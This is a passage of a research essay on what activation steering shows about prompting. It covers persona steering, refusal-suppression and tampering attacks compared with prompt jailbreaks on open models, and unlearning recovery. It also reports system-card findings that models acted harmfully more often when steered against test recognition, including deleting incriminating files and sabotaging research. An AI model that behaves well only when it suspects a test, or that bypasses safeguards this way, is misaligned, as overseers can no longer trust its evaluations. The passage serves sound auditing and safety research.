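They interpret the result in Bayesian terms, with examples as evidence for a persona and steering as a change in its prior probability. Since Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the strength of the evidence, output probabilities alone can't be used to tell which of the two changed. The interpretation depends on steering shifting the log odds by the same amount however many examples there are.

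The formula has been tested only on short answers, mostly yes or no, and it describes averages over many questions. It also holds only for moderate steering strengths, between −3 and 3 for some personas and between −1.5 and 1.5 for others. Outside these ranges, the effect no longer grows steadily with strength, and Bigelow and colleagues suggest that the activations have left the region where the model represents the concept in this way. If extreme states gave steering its advantage, one would expect to see that advantage outside these ranges. Steering had no clear effect on another model, phi-4-mini-instruct.

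Mishra and colleagues call the Bayesian view a useful abstraction but say it doesn't describe what happens inside the model. They argue that because steered activations are unreachable, there may be no series of examples that leads the model through the same internal states. They also cite their own test, in which adding examples moved the activations further from the steered ones.

The objection is correct about exact activations, but that standard is very strict. Two different prompts almost surely never share an activation either, so "Answer in German" and "Reply in German" would also count as different mechanisms. The objection doesn't affect the formula, which concerns output probabilities. But the formula can't establish that examples and steering change the same thing inside the model, because two controls can have effects that add up even if they work in different ways.

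### An experiment that could decide

To test the stronger claim, researchers would have to vary the distance from reachable states while keeping everything else the same. They could compare three methods on the same questions:

- free steering, at whatever strength works best;
- confined steering, which has the same choice of strengths but must keep the activations within a set distance of some that a prompt produces, at every position and layer;
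- optimized prompts, from a program that searches for text whose activations show the same shift as steering.

Confined steering could again use the distance between paraphrases as its limit, and researchers could adapt Heyman and Vandeputte's training method to enforce it. Luo and colleagues' repair would not be suitable, because it is designed to produce typical activations and doesn't account for how the positions fit together. Akar's program is a starting point for the optimized prompts.

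Each method should get the same number of attempts, and the methods should be compared at equal fluency and equal movement along the steering vector. If steering's advantage comes from distance from reachable states, free steering should still do best. If it comes from adjustable strength, confined steering should do just as well as free steering. If good vectors are just easier to find, the optimized prompts should catch up as the search gets longer. The test should also include long conversations, where prompting would fall behind if its effect fades, and both harmless and harmful traits, since only the harmful ones should provoke resistance.

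A more direct check is to move an activation further from the prompted activations without moving it further in the steering direction. For example, after confined steering has moved an activation 3 units along the steering vector, the researchers could push it 4 units at right angles to that vector. If this strengthens the behavior, distance may matter in itself, but if it only makes the reply less fluent, distance is just a harmful side effect. One random direction wouldn't be enough, so they should also try the sideways movement that free steering produces in later layers.

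A tie would show that the task didn't require unreachable states, but a win for free steering would be hard to interpret because the search might have missed a closer prompt. Truthfulness on Gemma-2-9B would be a good first test, since the model scored 92 there with steering, 72 with a prompt and 80 with neither.

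## What success with steering shows about the risk from prompts

If steering makes a model write instructions for a crime, an auditor will want to know whether a user could get the same instructions with a prompt. It is tempting to infer that because steering can make a model do something, some prompt can too. (The question matters less for open models, since anyone can download the weights and steer them.)

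### Seven models and one prompting method

Mishra and colleagues reject this inference because steered activations almost surely match no prompt. They also compared prompt and steering attacks on seven open models with up to 8 billion parameters, using 572 harmful requests. They made each request without an attack, with a simple prompt-side method that influences how the reply begins, and with steering that suppresses refusals. The table shows the percentage of replies that contained no phrase from a list of stock refusals.

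| Model | No attack | Prompt-side method | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 55.9 | 99.7 | 100 |
| gemma-3-270m-it | 49.8 | 99.3 | 99.0 |
| gemma-3-1b-it | 47.7 | 77.4 | 100 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 16.1 | 96.0 | 98.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 39.7 | 98.1 | 100 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 3.8 | 92.8 | 99.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct with latent adversarial training | 0 | 0 | 91.0 |

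In latent adversarial training, developers disturb a model's activations during training and teach it to behave safely anyway. The model trained this way resisted the prompt-side method every time, but steering got past its refusals on 91% of requests. So success with steering doesn't guarantee that a particular prompting method will work.

However, one simple method is a weak test of whether any prompt would work. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) attacked nine versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, including one with latent adversarial training, and report successful attacks on all the safety-trained versions. Fine-tuning worked especially well, as did Cascade, a commercial program that attacks over several turns of conversation. The 0% in the table may therefore be due more to the method than to the model.

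The theorem applies equally to the other six models, yet the prompt-side method succeeded on them at least 77% of the time. We therefore can't use the theorem to predict which models a prompt will break, because it rules out prompts that match the steered activations but doesn't rule out prompts that match the behavior. In one caption, Mishra and colleagues write that "steered model behavior is not exhibited by any real prompt". If "behavior" means what the model writes, their table contradicts this.

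As in the test with worked examples, the percentages don't measure how often the models gave harmful help. The Qwen model "succeeded" on 56% of requests without any attack. In one sample reply to the prompt-side method, a Gemma model started to comply and then added a strong warning.

### What the steering result adds

Steering can still provide evidence about the risk from prompts, because a prompt can only draw out knowledge that the model still has, unless the user supplies it. The same method of suppressing refusals worked on hundreds of different requests, and a single vector can't contain the answers to all of them. If the replies contained real answers, the content must have come from the model's weights. Safety training would then have taught the model to withhold the knowledge without removing it.

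A vector trained to produce one particular reply is weaker evidence, because the vector itself may store the reply. Kuratov and colleagues stored whole passages in single vectors. Che and colleagues guarded against this by designing each attack to work on any question.

An auditor learns little from a successful steering attack if steering succeeds on nearly every model. Suppose prompts can break 60 out of 100 models, and steering can break those 60 plus another 39. If steering breaks a particular model, the probability that a prompt can also break it rises only from 60% to about 61%. If steering fails, the model must be the one that neither method can break. In the seven-model comparison, steering succeeded at least 91% of the time on every model, so it hardly distinguished the model that resisted the prompt-side method from the six that didn't.

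### Testing a model harder than users can

A failed white-box attack can thus be more informative than a successful one. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) makes this part of its case for giving auditors access to a model's internals. An auditor who tests only prompts may miss a prompt that makes the model fail. Some failures are easier to find by changing activations, because activations represent concepts more abstractly than text does. They are also continuous, so a program can optimize them with gradients. If a model withstands such attacks, Casper and colleagues argue, the auditor can be more confident about its worst behavior, even if users only have black-box access.

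Their evidence that resistance to internal attacks indicates resistance to input attacks comes from image models. A model could also withstand an auditor's internal attacks and still be vulnerable to a prompt. Suppose it refuses a request however the auditor shifts its activations, up to a distance of 5. A long prompt might shift them by 8, or change them at positions the auditor left alone. Resistance to internal attacks is reassuring only to the extent that those attacks cover the changes prompts can make.

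*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that audits need at least black-box tests, partly because their results reflect how the system behaves in practice. A successful steering attack isn't guaranteed to reflect that behavior. Mishra and colleagues recommend reporting the success rates of prompts and steering separately.

### How well tampering predicted prompt attacks

Che and colleagues measured how the success of prompt attacks relates to the success of tampering with a model. They applied eight "unlearning" methods, which try to remove selected knowledge from a model, to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The knowledge in this case was biology that someone could misuse. They saved the model at several stages of each training run and added one published model, for a total of 65 models. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five prompt attacks and six kinds of tampering,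 and scored each attempt on a multiple-choice test.

The tampering included changes to both activations and weights. The activation attack changes only the layer 5 activations of a fixed introductory sentence, so it affects the question that follows more like a soft prompt than like ordinary steering. The weight attacks included removing the least important weights and briefly fine-tuning the model on biology papers or unrelated Wikipedia text.

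The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the four methods that best combined forgetting with preserving the model's other abilities. The original model scored 70%, and guessing would score about 25%.

| Unlearning method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation Rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24 | 38 | 71 |
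| PullBack & proJect | 31 | 32 | 64 |
| Random Misdirection for Unlearning | 26 | 34 | 57 |

On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best of the five prompt attacks. The UK AI Security Institute contributed a private attack to imitate one that a developer hasn't foreseen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models. Che and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can give a cautious estimate of what prompts might achieve. They compare this to designing a building for loads several times greater than it will carry.

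The estimate may be very cautious. For Representation Rerouting, prompts recovered 2 percentage points and tampering recovered 40. Either the five attacks missed much better prompts, or fine-tuning can recover knowledge that no prompt can. The experiment can't show which. Fine-tuning probably didn't teach the models much of this biology from scratch, since a single training step on 64 extracts from harmless biology papers raised the score by over 25 points for six of the eight methods.

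Predicting which models are more vulnerable is a different task from setting an upper estimate. Models on which the activation attack was more successful also tended to be more vulnerable to the five prompt attacks. The same was true of soft prompts, weight removal and fine-tuning on unrelated text. Correlations with the private attack were weaker, and only those for weight removal and fine-tuning on unrelated text remained clear.

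Che and colleagues also used the results of several attacks to predict the success of the strongest prompt attack on each model. With four attacks as predictors, the correlation was 0.77 when all four were prompt attacks and 0.83 when the set could include tampering attacks. Including tampering therefore improved the prediction somewhat, but prompt attacks alone provided most of the predictive power. Tampering results didn't consistently help to predict the success of the average prompt attack.

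The results were less encouraging for refusals, which are the usual target of steering. Among nine versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Che and colleagues found no clear correlation between the success of tampering and that of the five prompt attacks, though nine models are too few to be sure. The success of tampering correlated with that of Cascade, a multi-turn prompt attack, but tampering generally didn't outperform it. An auditor who treated tampering as an upper limit could therefore have underestimated what a multi-turn prompt attack can do. All the models in both experiments came from the same original model, so the relationship may differ for other models.

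### Whether a model uses the same direction on real text

Interpretability researchers face a similar problem when they use steering to explain how a model works. Even if adding a vector makes a model more honest, the model may not rely on that direction when it answers ordinary prompts honestly.

The theorem doesn't settle this question either, since a steered activation may still lie close to a natural one. Researchers need to check in unsteered runs whether the direction is active on the relevant text and whether its strength there predicts what the model does.

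Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), which describes the model's testing, includes both kinds of evidence. Anthropic wanted to know whether the model behaved well partly because it recognized tests, so the company gave it 100 invented scenarios in which it could misbehave, for example by deleting incriminating files. Without steering, the model never took the harmful action, but in over 80% of cases it wrote that the scenario might be a test.

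Anthropic then steered against several directions linked to recognizing tests. One came from subtracting the activations for a description of an ordinary conversation from those for a description of a test. Steering against any of these directions made the model mention testing less often. For most of them, the rate of harmful actions stayed at zero or rose to between 1% and 5%, and the highest rate was 8–9%. Steering with ten random directions at the same strength produced no harmful actions, so disturbing the model doesn't alone explain the increase.

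The effect also depended on the scenario. Harmful actions rose from zero to a few percent in 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, but stayed at zero in scenarios about financial crime.

These results support the claim that recognizing tests contributed to the model's good behavior in some scenarios. They don't show that the model would misbehave 8–9% of the time in real use, since steering may have changed more than its recognition of tests. In one example, the steered model deleted files without reasoning about it first, which Anthropic says is unusual when the model misbehaves without steering. The company suggests steering may have impaired the model's reasoning.

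Unsteered runs gave weak evidence of the same effect. Anthropic collected 1,000 replies from an earlier version of the model and measured how active four of the test-related features were. Among replies that didn't mention testing, the features predicted harmful actions only slightly better than chance. They may therefore influence ordinary behavior, but they explain little of its variation.

The natural way to check the steering result is to write prompts with scenarios realistic enough that the model doesn't recognize them as tests. Anthropic also concludes that more realistic tests are needed. Steering helps by showing which scenarios to rewrite first.

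### When the right answer is known

Researchers can check this use of steering on a model whose behavior outside tests they already know. Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, trained a model to add type hints (optional labels in Python code) more often during tests than in normal use. They first trained it on documents describing this habit and a cue that always signals a test, then reinforced the habit directly. Steering made the model write code during tests as it would in normal use, even though the vector came from the model before this training.

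Steering can correctly predict what a model does on unsteered text. But type hints are harmless, and the researchers had trained the model to follow a simple habit with a known cue. A model's recognition of tests may affect harmful behavior in more complicated ways.

Anthropic has continued to use such steering. In Claude Opus 4.6, it led to "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior", according to the system card, as quoted in *Avoiding steering awareness by optimizing steering*. The model mainly cooperated more with harmful instructions and misuse, and auditors can also test for this with prompts alone.

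Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 instead describes reading activations without changing them. A separate network translated activations into short descriptions, mostly for conversations that monitoring had flagged as concerning. In one simulated conversation, the model supported a user who had become dependent on it. Several descriptions referred to a graded exercise, although nobody had mentioned grading.

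A prompt produced these activations, so a prompt can reach them. But the descriptions may be inaccurate, and finding a concept in an activation doesn't show that the concept affected the reply. In other conversations, the descriptions indicated that the model had recognized a test of whether it would refuse, yet it complied. Recognizing a test therefore doesn't always make a model behave better, and finding out when it does requires an experiment that changes the activations or the prompt.
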